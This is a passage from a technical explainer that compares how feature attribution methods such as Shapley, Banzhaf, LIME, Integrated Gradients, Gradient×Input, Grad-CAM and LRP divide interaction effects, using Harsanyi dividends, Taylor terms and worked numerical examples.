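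Integrated Gradients still needs those gradients to exist along its path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a model that outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂, with the input at (1, 1) and the baseline at (0, 0). The two features are equal everywhere on the straight line between these points, so the whole path lies on a kink where the gradient doesn't exist, and the method can't produce a score. The synergy functions are still defined. They are x₁ and x₂ for the individual features and minus the smaller of the two for the pair.

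## How masking methods share out interaction effects

Masking methods calculate their scores from masked outputs alone. Every masked output is a sum of dividends, so the scores are weighted sums of dividends, and the powers in the Taylor terms don't affect how the scores divide an interaction. A method that gives x₁ half of a pair's dividend also gives x₁ half of every Taylor term in that pair's group.

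Most of these methods start from a feature's marginal effect, which is the change in output when feature i joins a set S of features that are already present:

f(x_{S∪{i}}) − f(x_S) = the sum of H(T) over all sets T that contain i and whose other members all belong to S

The masked output for S∪{i} includes the dividends of all subsets of S∪{i}, and the masked output for S includes those of all subsets of S, so subtracting the second from the first leaves only the dividends of subsets that contain i. In the study-room example, adding the book to an empty scene raises the output by 3, while adding it to a scene that already has the desk and the lamp raises it by 3 + 2 = 5. The methods differ in which sets S they use and how much weight they give each one.

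### Leave-one-out and its variants

Leave-one-out adds the feature when all the others are already present. The sum then covers every set that contains the feature, so each member of a set receives the set's whole dividend. Adding up the scores therefore counts an interaction effect between k features k times, which is why the total is 18 rather than 12 in the running example.

At the other extreme, the standalone score measures the effect of adding a feature when no others are present. It equals the feature's independent effect and includes no interaction effect. *InstaSHAP* (2025), which concerns models built from simple additive parts, calls this score "leave-one-in". In the running example, the standalone scores are 4 and 2, which leaves the interaction effect of 6 unassigned. For the spam filter that responds to either of two phrases, the standalone scores are both 1, while the leave-one-out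 scores are both 0.

Prediction Difference averages leave-one-out scores over several baselines. Deng and colleagues prove that it gives each member the whole interaction effect at every baseline and then takes the mean. In the running example, the independent effect of x₁ and the interaction effect are 4 and 6 with a baseline of (0, 0), so x₁ scores 10. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5) they are 4.25 and 2.25, so x₁ scores 6.5. If the two baselines are equally likely, Prediction Difference gives x₁ 8.25. The shares are the same at both baselines and only the dividends change. (The baseline value of x₂ doesn't affect this score, because leave-one-out never masks x₂ when it scores x₁. It only affects how the score splits into an independent effect and an interaction effect.)

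Occlusion-patch divides an image into patches, masks one patch at a time, and assigns the resulting change in output to every pixel in the patch. Masking a patch removes the dividend of every set that includes at least one of its pixels. Each pixel's attribution therefore includes the independent effects of the other pixels in its patch, as well as interaction effects that involve any of those pixels but not the pixel itself.

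For example, suppose an image has four pixels in two patches, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the model's only effect is an interaction of 6 between pixels 1 and 3. Masking either patch removes this interaction, so all four pixels score 6, including pixels 2 and 4, which don't affect the model's output. In a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the independent effect of a single pixel appears in all 256 scores. Reporting one score per patch avoids this, and amounts to leave-one-out with patches as the features.

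### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal effect over all the orders in which the features can be added. A set's dividend appears only when all its members are present, so the last member added receives all of it. Each of the set's k members is last in 1/k of the orders, so each receives 1/k of the dividend on average, and features outside the set receive none of it.

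Deng and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. In a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i weights the effect of adding i to a set S by |S|!(n − 1 − |S|)!/n!. Feature i's share of H(T) is the sum of these weights over all sets S that contain the rest of T but not i. For a pair in a model with three features, these sets are the partner alone, with a weight of 1/6, and the partner with the third feature, with a weight of 1/3, so the share is 1/2. An identity for binomial coefficients shows that when T has k features, the share is 1/k for any n.

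### A rule that covers several methods

Suppose we score feature i by its average marginal effect when each of the other features is present independently with probability t. The dividend of a set of k features that includes i is part of this marginal effect only when the other k − 1 features in the set are all present. This happens with probability t^(k−1), so feature i receives that fraction of the dividend.

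If t is itself random, the share is the mean of t^(k−1). The Shapley value corresponds to drawing t uniformly between 0 and 1. If every feature independently gets an arrival time drawn this way, all arrival orders are equally likely, and when feature i arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t. The mean of t^(k−1) is then 1/k, as before.

Fixing t at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, introduced in 1965. It weights all sets of other features equally, and each member of a set of k features receives 1/2^(k−1) of that set's dividend.

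The table also includes the average of the standalone and leave-one-out scores. *InstaSHAP* describes this average, which it calls the Archipelago value, as a way to score sets of features, but it also works for single features. The last two columns show the scores in the study-room example.

| Method | Probability t | Share of each member, for k ≥ 2 | Sum of the shares | Book | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
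| Standalone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2^(k−1) | k/2^(k−1) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/k | 1 | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| Average of standalone and leave-one-out | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1/2 | k/2 | 4 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | k | 5 | 2 |

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the average in the fourth row all split a pair's dividend in half, so they give (7, 5) in the running example. Their shares differ when three or more features interact. For a set of ten, the Banzhaf shares are 1/512 each and add up to about 2% of the effect, while the shares in the fourth row add up to five times the effect.

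Among the methods that follow this rule, only the Shapley value allocates every effect completely. Complete allocation requires the mean of t^(k−1) to be 1/k for every k. The only distribution between 0 and 1 with those means is the uniform distribution, which gives the Shapley value.

Some masking methods use marginal effects but choose the weights differently. WeightedSHAP adjusts the weights to suit the prediction it explains. *TaylorPODA* (Tang, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) writes WeightedSHAP's scores as weighted sums of Taylor terms. Feature i's share of H(T) is the total weight on the sets that contain every other feature in T. When T contains only i, every set counts, so i receives exactly its independent effect only if its weights add up to one.

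RISE, a method for images, scores a feature by the average output when that feature is present. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains that RISE resembles the Banzhaf value but doesn't subtract the outputs for sets without the feature. If the other features are each present half the time, a member of a set of k features receives 1/2^(k−1) of the set's dividend, and a feature outside the set receives 1/2^k. In the running example, x₁ scores the average of 4 and 12, which is 8, and x₂ scores the average of 2 and 12, which is 7. RISE always ranks features in the same order as the Banzhaf value, because each RISE score is half the feature's Banzhaf value plus the average of all the masked outputs.

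### Does LIME fit the framework?

The linear function that LIME fits to the outputs of randomly masked inputs has the form

f(x_S) ≈ β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not, and the slope βᵢ is the feature's score. The fit minimises the squared error, with more weight on versions closer to the original input.

LIME's attributions can be split into shares of the Harsanyi dividends, although Tang and colleagues state that LIME can't be decomposed within the Taylor framework because it fits a substitute model. The slopes of a least-squares fit are linear in the outputs, so if one model is the sum of two others, its slopes are the sums of theirs. As we saw earlier, any model's masked outputs are a sum of pure ANDs, each multiplied by a dividend. The share of H(T) that LIME gives a feature is therefore the slope that feature would get if the model were a pure AND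 of the features in T.

We can check this with three features and a pure AND of the first two. If the fit weights all eight masked versions equally, each slope is the average output with the feature present minus the average with it absent.

- With feature 1 present, two of the four outputs are 1, and with it absent none are. Its share is 1/2, and so is that of feature 2.
- With feature 3 present, one of the four outputs is 1, and the same is true with it absent. Its share is 0.

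These are the Banzhaf shares. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares many masking methods, notes that equal weights always give the Banzhaf value when the fit has no penalty on large slopes. Giving weight only to the full input and the versions with one feature masked leaves as many outputs as coefficients, so the fit matches every output exactly and its slopes are the leave-one-out scores. Giving weight only to the baseline and the versions with one feature present produces the standalone scores. Another set of weights gives the Shapley value.

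LIME's default weights match none of these. They fall off exponentially with distance from the original input, at a rate set by the bandwidth parameter. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* describes these weights as difficult to analyse and gives only numerical results for them, but two earlier papers, both by the same two researchers, give exact formulas for the shares.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, studied the image version of LIME, which divides a picture into small regions and switches each one on or off with probability 1/2. They considered a detector that responds only if k particular regions are all present. When the bandwidth is large, each of those regions gets a slope of about 1/2^(k−1), and the others get about 0. When they ran LIME on a handwritten digit with 1,000 masked versions, the slopes were close to these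 values. They describe the importance as "evenly divided" between the regions, but the shares don't add up to the whole effect. With four regions, each gets 1/8, so half of the effect is missing.

With few features, the default bandwidth matters more. For a pure AND of two features out of three, the formula gives each member 0.77 and the third feature 0.008, so a feature outside the interaction can receive a share, though here it's very small. Versions with most features present get larger weights, which moves the members' shares towards those of leave-one-out.

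The text version, which Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) analysed in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, samples differently. It first picks how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, then picks which ones. With three words and a large bandwidth, an interaction between two of them gives 1/3 of its value to each of the two and −1/6 to the third. With n words, each word outside the pair gets −1/(n(n − 1)), which shrinks quickly as the text gets longer and is about −0.001 for 30 words.

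For long texts and a large bandwidth, the formulas for LIME give each word in a set of k words a share of 6/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of the set's interaction. The t^(k−1) rule gives the same share if t has the density 6t(1 − t), which peaks at t = 1/2. In a set of ten words, each word's share is about 0.045, compared with 0.1 under the Shapley value and 0.002 under the Banzhaf value. LIME samples texts and images differently, so it divides the same interaction differently in each.

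The bandwidth can even change the sign of a score. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Since the dividends don't depend on the bandwidth, the reversal must come from changes in the word's shares of them. The default bandwidth is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose one.

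By default LIME also penalises large slopes, but this penalty keeps the slopes linear in the outputs. With thousands of samples and a few dozen features, the penalty has a tiny effect. Feature selection is a more serious obstacle to linearity. Many users let LIME pick a handful of features before the final fit, and if that choice depends on the outputs, the scores are no longer linear in them. Tang and colleagues are right about this use of LIME, but not about the plain fit.

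### The Weighted Möbius Score

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld collect such rules in a single formula. The score of a set S is

A(S) = Σ over T of w(S, T) × H(T)

The weights w(S, T) form a table with a row for each set S that receives a score and a column for each effect T. Methods that score single features use only the single-feature rows, which contain the shares derived above, and methods that score pairs or larger sets use the other rows. The Shapley value gives each feature in T a weight of 1/|T|, leave-one-out gives each a weight of 1, and the standalone score gives a feature a weight of 1 only when T contains that feature alone. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld take leave-one-out and the standalone score from the study of cause and effect, where they are called total indirect effect and pure indirect effect, respectively.

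Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call a method faithful if w(S, T) is zero whenever S and T have no features in common. RISE doesn't meet this condition, and neither does LIME when it gives a share of an interaction to features outside it. Occlusion-patch fails the condition when it scores single pixels but meets it when it gives each patch a single score. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld also list LIME as an approximation of the Shapley value, but this is accurate only with suitable weights. On images with many regions, LIME's shares are much closer to those of the Banzhaf value than to those of the Shapley value.

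The first experiment applied the standalone score and the dividends of pairs to BERT-large, a language model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The features were the model's internal representations of the words at each layer, in 100 sentences. "Not" and "bad" had negative standalone scores but a positive dividend as a pair. "Jolly" and "surprise" had positive standalone scores and a negative dividend, which is the saturation described earlier. Interactions were strongest in the lower layers and vanished by the last one, because the final decision at that layer uses only one special token, which has nothing to interact with.

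### Dividing the credit for a worked example

Their second experiment concerns chain-of-thought prompting, which means showing a language model a worked example with its intermediate steps. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a name. The prompt showed how to do this for "Bill Gates", using three sentences:

1. The last letter of "Bill" is "l".
2. The last letter of "Gates" is "s".
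3. Concatenating them is "ls".

The prompt then continued with "The answer is ls" and a question about a new name. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld treated the three sentences as features and removed them in every combination. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and set the output to 1 if its response contained the correct letters and 0 otherwise. They tried 100 names and averaged the results over the 77 that the model got wrong with all three sentences removed. The baseline output is therefore 0.

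| Sentences present | Share of names correct | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.000 | −0.987 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.000 | −0.571 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.000 | −0.558 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.000 | 0.558 |

This is close to a logical OR of three features, so the signs of the dividends follow the pattern described earlier. The first sentence alone corrects all 77 answers, the second corrects 76 and the third corrects 44.

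The first sentence's scores follow from the shares:

- Shapley value: 1.000 + (−0.987 − 0.571)/2 + 0.558/3 = 0.407
- Banzhaf value: 1.000 + (−0.987 − 0.571)/2 + 0.558/4 ≈ 0.36
- Leave-one-out: 1.000 − 0.987 − 0.571 + 0.558 = 0

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld report the Shapley and leave-one-out scores for all three sentences, and one can calculate the Banzhaf values from the same dividends:

| Method | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sum |
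|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.571 | 2.558 |
| Shapley value | 0.407 | 0.400 | 0.193 | 1.000 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.360 | 0.354 | 0.146 | 0.860 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the method, the first sentence gets all, some or none of the credit, although every method starts from the same seven dividends. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call leave-one-out "entirely uninformative" here because it repeats the interaction effects for each sentence. That seems too harsh. Leave-one-out's zeros don't show that one can delete all three sentences, but they correctly show that one can delete any single sentence without losing accuracy, which is useful to someone who wants a shorter prompt.

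Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld then split the first sentence into three phrases, "The last letter", 'of "Bill"' and 'is "l"', and repeated the test on 76 names that the model got wrong without them. The phrases had dividends of 0.605, 0.855 and 1.000, so 'is "l"' was enough by itself to correct every answer. The pairs had dividends of −0.566 (first and second phrases), −0.618 (first and third) and −0.868 (second and third), and the dividend for all three together was 0.579. The phrases' Shapley values were 0.206, 0.331 and 0.450, in the same order.

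The reported leave-one-out scores are zero for all three phrases, but the reported dividends contradict this for the last one, 'is "l"'. The dividends that involve it are 1.000, −0.618, −0.868 and 0.579, which add up to about 0.09. Removing the phrase lowers the number of correct answers from 75 to 68.

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest that the worked example may help by emphasising key phrases rather than by guiding the model through the steps. The scores are consistent with this, but they come from one older model on one simple task. A fragment such as 'is "l"' might also prompt the model to write out the steps itself. The test can't rule this out because it checks only whether the correct letters appear in the response.

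## How gradient methods share out interaction effects

Unlike masking methods, gradient methods use slopes, and x₁² has a different slope from x₁. The powers in a Taylor term therefore affect how these methods divide it.

### Integrated Gradients divides each term by degree

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients. Its formula matches the Aumann–Shapley method, which economists use to divide the cost of a project among its participants. The score of feature i is

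aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

Here t is the position on the straight line from the baseline (0) to the input (1).

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, treat this formula as a linear operator, which turns a model into a score. Linearity lets us score each Taylor term separately and add up the results. Take a term I(κ) with total degree d:

1. At position t on the line, each difference xⱼ − bⱼ has shrunk to t times its full size.
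2. Differentiating the term with respect to xᵢ brings down a factor of κᵢ and lowers the power of xᵢ − bᵢ by one. The d − 1 powers that remain contribute a factor of t^(d−1).
3. Multiplying by xᵢ − bᵢ restores the missing power, which leaves κᵢ t^(d−1) I(κ).
4. The integral of t^(d−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/d.

The share of feature i is therefore κᵢ/d, its degree divided by the total degree. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give essentially this proof, and Deng and colleagues reach the same formula by expanding the gradient. (With infinitely many terms, the shares never exceed one, so the scores converge if the Taylor series converges absolutely at the input.)

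A term with a single feature goes entirely to that feature, a feature gets nothing from terms that don't contain it, and the shares of each term add up to one. Integrated Gradients divides 6x₁²x₂ into 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, while the Shapley value gives 3 to each.

The rule makes sense in terms of percentages, because all features grow by the same percentage at each point on the line from a zero baseline. A 1% increase in x₁ raises x₁²x₂ by about 2%, and a 1% increase in x₂ raises it by 1%, so x₁ accounts for two-thirds of the growth along the whole line.

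### The shares depend on the path

Sundararajan and colleagues also define a wider family, path methods, which add up gradients along any smooth path from the baseline to the input. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(b), but different paths divide the terms differently. For example, if x₁ moves as t while x₂ lags behind, moving as t², then x₁ gets half of x₁²x₂ instead of two-thirds. If x₂ finishes moving before x₁ starts, x₁ gets all of it.

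Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it's the only single path that always gives interchangeable features equal scores. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths can also do this, as the Shapley value does by averaging over the paths that move one feature at a time. Symmetry is therefore not a reason to choose between the straight line and the Shapley value.

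(A variant called Guided Integrated Gradients, which Sarpong and Commey describe, uses a path that depends on the model's own gradients. How it divides a term depends on the rest of the model, so no fixed rule like κᵢ/d applies.)

### When Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree

If each of the k features in a term has degree one, the total degree is k and κᵢ/d is 1/k, which is the Shapley share. The two methods therefore agree on any model whose interactions are plain products such as x₁x₂ or x₁x₂x₃. The independent effects can take any form, since both methods assign each one entirely to its own feature.

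*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) credits this observation to Sun and Sundararajan (2011). *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves it for products of any number of features and for any baseline.

The two methods agree on any single Taylor term in which every feature has the same degree. With a baseline of zero, for example, both split x₁²x₂² in half. But around a baseline of (1, 1), the expansion of the same function includes the term 2(x₁ − 1)²(x₂ − 1), which they divide differently. Plain products such as x₁x₂ don't cause this disagreement, because no feature's degree exceeds one at any baseline.

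Feng and colleagues also work out both scores for x₁x₂² with a general baseline. Subtracting one from the other shows that the Shapley value gives x₁ more, by

(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)²/6

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients attributions to x₁ differ by one-sixth of the Taylor term with degree vector [1, 2]. The Shapley value gives x₁ half of that term, Integrated Gradients gives it a third, and the two methods divide all the other terms identically.

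Feng and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by generating 10,000 examples from a known formula, training a ReLU network on them and comparing the two methods at 100 inputs. They did this for one formula without interactions and another that included x₁x₂, 0.5x₃x₄², 2max(x₅, x₆) and 1.5|x₇ + x₈|. They conclude that the differences are "not excessively big" and recommend the Shapley value because it also works for models built from decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

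The test's design kept some of the differences small. The features ranged from −1 to 2 and every baseline value was 0.5, so by the formula above, the two scores for 0.5x₃x₄² can differ by at most 0.28. Larger differences are possible for 2max(x₅, x₆), which is 3 above its baseline value when x₅ = 2 and x₆ = 1.9. Integrated Gradients gives all 3 to x₅, while the Shapley value gives 1.6 to x₅ and 1.4 to x₆.

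### Arguments for each way of splitting

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the example x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ to argue for dividing an interaction in proportion to each feature's exponent. If the baseline is zero and both features equal 2, the output is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives half of this to each feature, which they find "unsophisticated", while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁.

However, a feature's degree depends on how the dataset records it. The volume of a room with a square floor is side² × height, so Integrated Gradients gives two-thirds of it to the side and one-third to the height. If the dataset lists the floor area instead of the side, the volume is area × height and each feature gets half. The Shapley value gives half to each feature in both cases, because the masked outputs are the same. (Changing the units from feet to metres affects neither method.)

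Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list two further conditions that separate the methods. The first, proportionality, requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Integrated Gradients satisfies this because such a model has the same partial derivative with respect to every feature at each point. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), it divides the output of 64 into 16 and 48, while the Shapley value divides it into 19 and 45.

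The second condition, demand monotonicity, requires that if increasing a feature never lowers the model's output, increasing it never lowers its score. The Shapley value satisfies this condition, but Integrated Gradients doesn't. One example is a model that outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of zero for both. At (1, 3) the output is 1, and Integrated Gradients gives all of it to x₁. If x₁ rises to 4, the output rises to 3, but x₂ is now smaller and gets all the credit, so the score of x₁ falls from 1 to 0. Its Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues use the (1, 3) case and call the choice between the two methods' answers "somewhat subjective".

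Deng and colleagues suggest that the Shapley value may suit images better, because Integrated Gradients is biased towards bright pixels. The shares don't depend on brightness, since Integrated Gradients splits x₁x₂ equally however bright each pixel is. But the bias can still arise indirectly. In (x₁ + x₂)³, the brighter pixel has the higher degree in the larger of the two mixed terms, so it gets 48 instead of 45.

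### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients averages the scores from Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Sarpong and Commey draw the baselines from the data, while Deng and colleagues give noisy copies of the input as an example. To estimate the average without calculating a full integral for each baseline, one can draw a baseline and a position t at random, multiply the gradient there by xᵢ − bᵢ, and average over many draws.

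The share of each Taylor term is still κᵢ/d, but every baseline has its own Taylor terms. Here are the results for the running example with two baselines:

| Baseline | Independent effect of x₁ | Independent effect of x₂ | Interaction effect | Part of the interaction given to x₁ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | (8, 4) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 4.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 | (5.5, 3.25) |

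If the two baselines are equally likely, Expected Gradients assigns 6.75 to x₁ and about 3.63 to x₂. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average baseline output.

With the second baseline, the interaction effect of 2.25 is the sum of two Taylor terms, 1.5 with degree vector [1, 1] and 0.75 with degree vector [2, 1]. Feature x₁ gets half of the first term and two-thirds of the second, or 1.25 in total. This is 56% of the effect, compared with 67% for the first baseline, although the rule for dividing terms is the same.

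### Why dividends are too coarse for these methods

Deng and colleagues also write each method's scores in terms of dividends. They define a feature's share of a dividend as the amount the feature receives from it, divided by the dividend. This share is always 1/k for the Shapley value, but for Integrated Gradients it depends on which Taylor terms make up the dividend and may be undefined.

Each feature's share of the dividend is undefined for x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂² at (1, 1). In this earlier example, the dividend is zero but Integrated Gradients gives the features 1/3 and −1/3, so the share of x₁ would be 1/3 divided by 0.

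The ratio is also unhelpful when the terms nearly cancel. If the second term is 0.9x₁x₂² instead, the dividend is 0.1, and Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 0.367 and x₂ −0.267, or 367% and −267% of the dividend. The Taylor terms explain these values, since x₁ still gets two-thirds of one term and one-third of the other.

In the original example, the Shapley value gives both features 0 because masking them doesn't change the output. But a small increase in x₁ from its current value would raise the output, and a small increase in x₂ would lower it. The scores of 1/3 and −1/3 reflect these opposite slopes, which cancel at every point on the path.

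### Two readings of Gradient×Input

The formula for Gradient×Input is

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Deng and colleagues expand the model around the input x, not the baseline, and use the expansion to calculate f(0). Rearranging it gives

f(x) − f(0) = Σ xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ + terms of higher total degree

On this reading, Gradient×Input keeps each feature's term of total degree one and drops the rest. In the running example, the terms of total degree one, two and three contribute 26, −20 and 6, which add up to 12, but Gradient×Input keeps only the 26.

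The other reading expands around a baseline of zero, as for the other methods. Differentiating a term with respect to xᵢ and then multiplying by xᵢ gives back the same term, multiplied by κᵢ. The share is therefore the feature's degree, without dividing by the total degree:

| Taylor term | Value | Given to x₁ | Given to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x₁ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2x₂² | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 6x₁²x₂ | 6 | 12 | 6 |
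| Sum | 12 | 16 | 10 |

Gradient×Input counts each term as many times as its total degree, which explains the scores of 16 and 10. Without the interaction, the method gave (4, 4) because it counts 2x₂² twice.

Both readings of Gradient×Input are correct because they concern different terms. The method ignores interactions in the expansion around the input, but counts those in the expansion around the baseline several times. In the example, the term for x₁ in the expansion around the input is 16, and 12 of this comes from an interaction in the expansion around the baseline.

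Derivatives at the baseline are easy to confuse with derivatives at the input. Deng and colleagues define their Taylor terms with derivatives at the baseline, but their entry for Gradient×Input uses the same symbol for a term whose derivative is taken at the input. Sarpong and Commey call Gradient×Input the first-order term of the expansion "around the origin". Derivatives at the origin would give scores of (4, 0) instead of (16, 10).

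This also explains why Deng and colleagues report zero error for Gradient×Input in their tests. Their formula for its scores is the definition of the method, so the formula and the method always give the same scores. The zero error is therefore not evidence that Gradient×Input fits the expansion around the baseline, which they used for the other methods.

### Can one system cover all these methods?

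The claim that one system covers all these methods holds only if every method uses the same expansion. Either point would do. Here are the shares for a feature in a term with k features and total degree d, with the baseline at zero for Gradient×Input:

| Method | Expanding around the baseline | Expanding around the input |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | κᵢ/d | κᵢ/d |
| Shapley value | 1/k | 1/k |
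| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 if the term contains no other feature, otherwise 0 |
| Gradient×Input | κᵢ | 1 if d = 1, otherwise 0 |

Expanding around the input means starting with every feature present and moving back to the baseline. The straight line and the set of all possible orders are the same in both directions, so the first two rows don't change. Leave-one-out moves only one feature back to the baseline, so it includes only the terms that contain that feature and no others.

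The list by Deng and colleagues takes the entry for Gradient×Input from the right-hand column and the entries for the other three methods from the left, so subtracting one of those three from the Gradient×Input entry doesn't explain why the two methods disagree. Entries taken only from the left-hand column can be compared. In that column, x₁ gets 12 from the interaction under Gradient×Input and 4 under Integrated Gradients, and x₂ gets 6 and 2.

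Each expansion still has to converge. For the earlier logistic unit, with its input at (2, 2), the series around the input converges at the baseline even though the series around the baseline doesn't converge at the input. Expanding around the input is therefore sometimes better, but the terms then no longer add up to the dividends we get by starting from the baseline.

### From one gradient to many

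Software usually approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients by averaging the gradient at a number of points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 evaluations. As Sarpong and Commey note, Gradient×Input is the approximation with one step and a zero baseline. If we take the gradient at the end of each step, the running example gives:

| Steps | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
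| 1 (Gradient×Input) | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 8.62 | 4.51 | 13.13 |
| 100 | 8.06 | 4.05 | 12.11 |
| Exact integral | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The gradient of a term of total degree d grows as t^(d−1), which averages 1/d as t goes from 0 to 1. Gradient×Input uses only the final value, 1, so it overcounts the term by a factor of d.

Overcounting terms doesn't always make the scores too large. Sundararajan and colleagues object to gradients because a model can be flat at the input, which gives a feature a score of zero even though it changed the output. For example, the smooth function 1 − e^(−x) rises from 0 to 0.99 between x = 0 and x = 5, but Gradient×Input gives the feature only 0.03 at x = 5. The Taylor terms there are 5, −12.5, 20.8 and so on, with alternating signs. Gradient×Input multiplies each term by its degree, and the resulting terms almost cancel.

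(In a ReLU network without bias terms, which are constants added inside the network, halving the input halves the output. The gradient is then the same all along the line from zero, so Gradient×Input equals Integrated Gradients exactly. LRP-ε, a layer-by-layer method, also gives these scores in such networks.)

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains image classifiers built from convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns. Such a layer has many channels, each with a grid of activations showing how strongly its pattern appears at each location. Grad-CAM usually takes the last of these layers and calculates its scores in three steps:

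1. For each channel, average the gradient of the class score over all locations. This average is the channel's weight.
2. Multiply each activation by its channel's weight.
3. At each location, add up the results over all channels and replace negative totals with zero.

Deng and colleagues analyse Grad-CAM's scores before it removes the negative totals. They treat the activations as the input features and replace the layers above them with a linear function that multiplies each activation by its channel's weight. Grad-CAM is then Gradient×Input applied to this linear function. All the terms of a linear function have total degree one, so both readings of Gradient×Input give the same result, and each activation receives all of its own term.

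Grad-CAM's stand-in for the upper layers leaves out any interactions the real layers have. Suppose a channel has two locations with activations 3 and 1, and the upper layers multiply them, so the output is 3. The gradients are 1 and 3. The channel's weight is the average of these, 2, so Grad-CAM gives the locations 6 and 2. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give 1.5 to each. Grad-CAM scores the first location three times as high as the second, although neither contributes anything without the other, and its scores total 8, well above the output of 3.

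For some networks the stand-in is exact, apart from a constant. Sarpong and Commey describe the standard case, a network that averages each channel over all locations and then applies a linear layer. The gradient is then the same at every location in a channel, so averaging it loses no information.

HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient. This is Gradient×Input applied to the real upper layers, so it counts their interactions several times. In the two-location example, it gives 3 to each location, for a total of 6, because the product has total degree two. Both methods divide effects among activations, not pixels, so their scores don't show how pixels interact in the layers below.

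## How layer-by-layer methods share out interaction effects

Each unit in a layer of a neural network combines the outputs of units in the layer below. Layer-by-layer methods work backward from a score for the output unit, dividing it among the units that feed into it and repeating this until the scores reach the input features. A single backward pass scores every feature, whereas masking methods have to run the network again for each masked input.

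### Passing scores backwards

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP, whose scores they call relevance. The procedure is:

1. Set the score of the output unit to the prediction f(x).
2. Divide each unit's score among its inputs according to some rule.
3. Give each lower unit the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds.
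4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to the input features.

If every division is complete, the scores have the same total at every layer. Bach and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't determine the rule. For example, suppose two features contribute 3 and −1 to a linear classifier, which outputs 2. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the contributions' absolute values gives 1.5 and 0.5. The total is right, but the second feature gets a positive score even though it lowers the output.

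The methods below differ only in the rule they use in step 2. A typical unit computes

y = g(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ + c)

Here zᵢ is the contribution of input i (its value times its weight), c is the unit's bias and g is its activation function. We can treat a single unit as a small model, with its inputs as the features and y as the output, and calculate its dividends in the usual way.

### One ReLU unit

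A ReLU unit with input contributions of 3 and −1, no bias and a baseline of zero outputs 2 with both inputs present, 3 with only the first, and 0 with only the second, because ReLU turns −1 into 0. The dividends are 3 for the first input, 0 for the second and 2 − 3 − 0 = −1 for the pair. The second input has no effect by itself, but it lowers the output by 1 when the first is present.

| Method | How it divides the unit's score | First input | Second input | Who receives the −1 |
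|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | In proportion to the contributions, with the bias counted as one of them | 3 | −1 | Second input |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | In proportion to the changes in the contributions from their baseline values | 3 | −1 | Second input |
| Deep Taylor | Among the positive contributions only, in proportion | 2 | 0 | First input |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | Between the positive and the negative group by Shapley value, then in proportion within each group | 2.5 | −0.5 | Half each |
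| Deep SHAP | By the Shapley value of each input | 2.5 | −0.5 | Half each |

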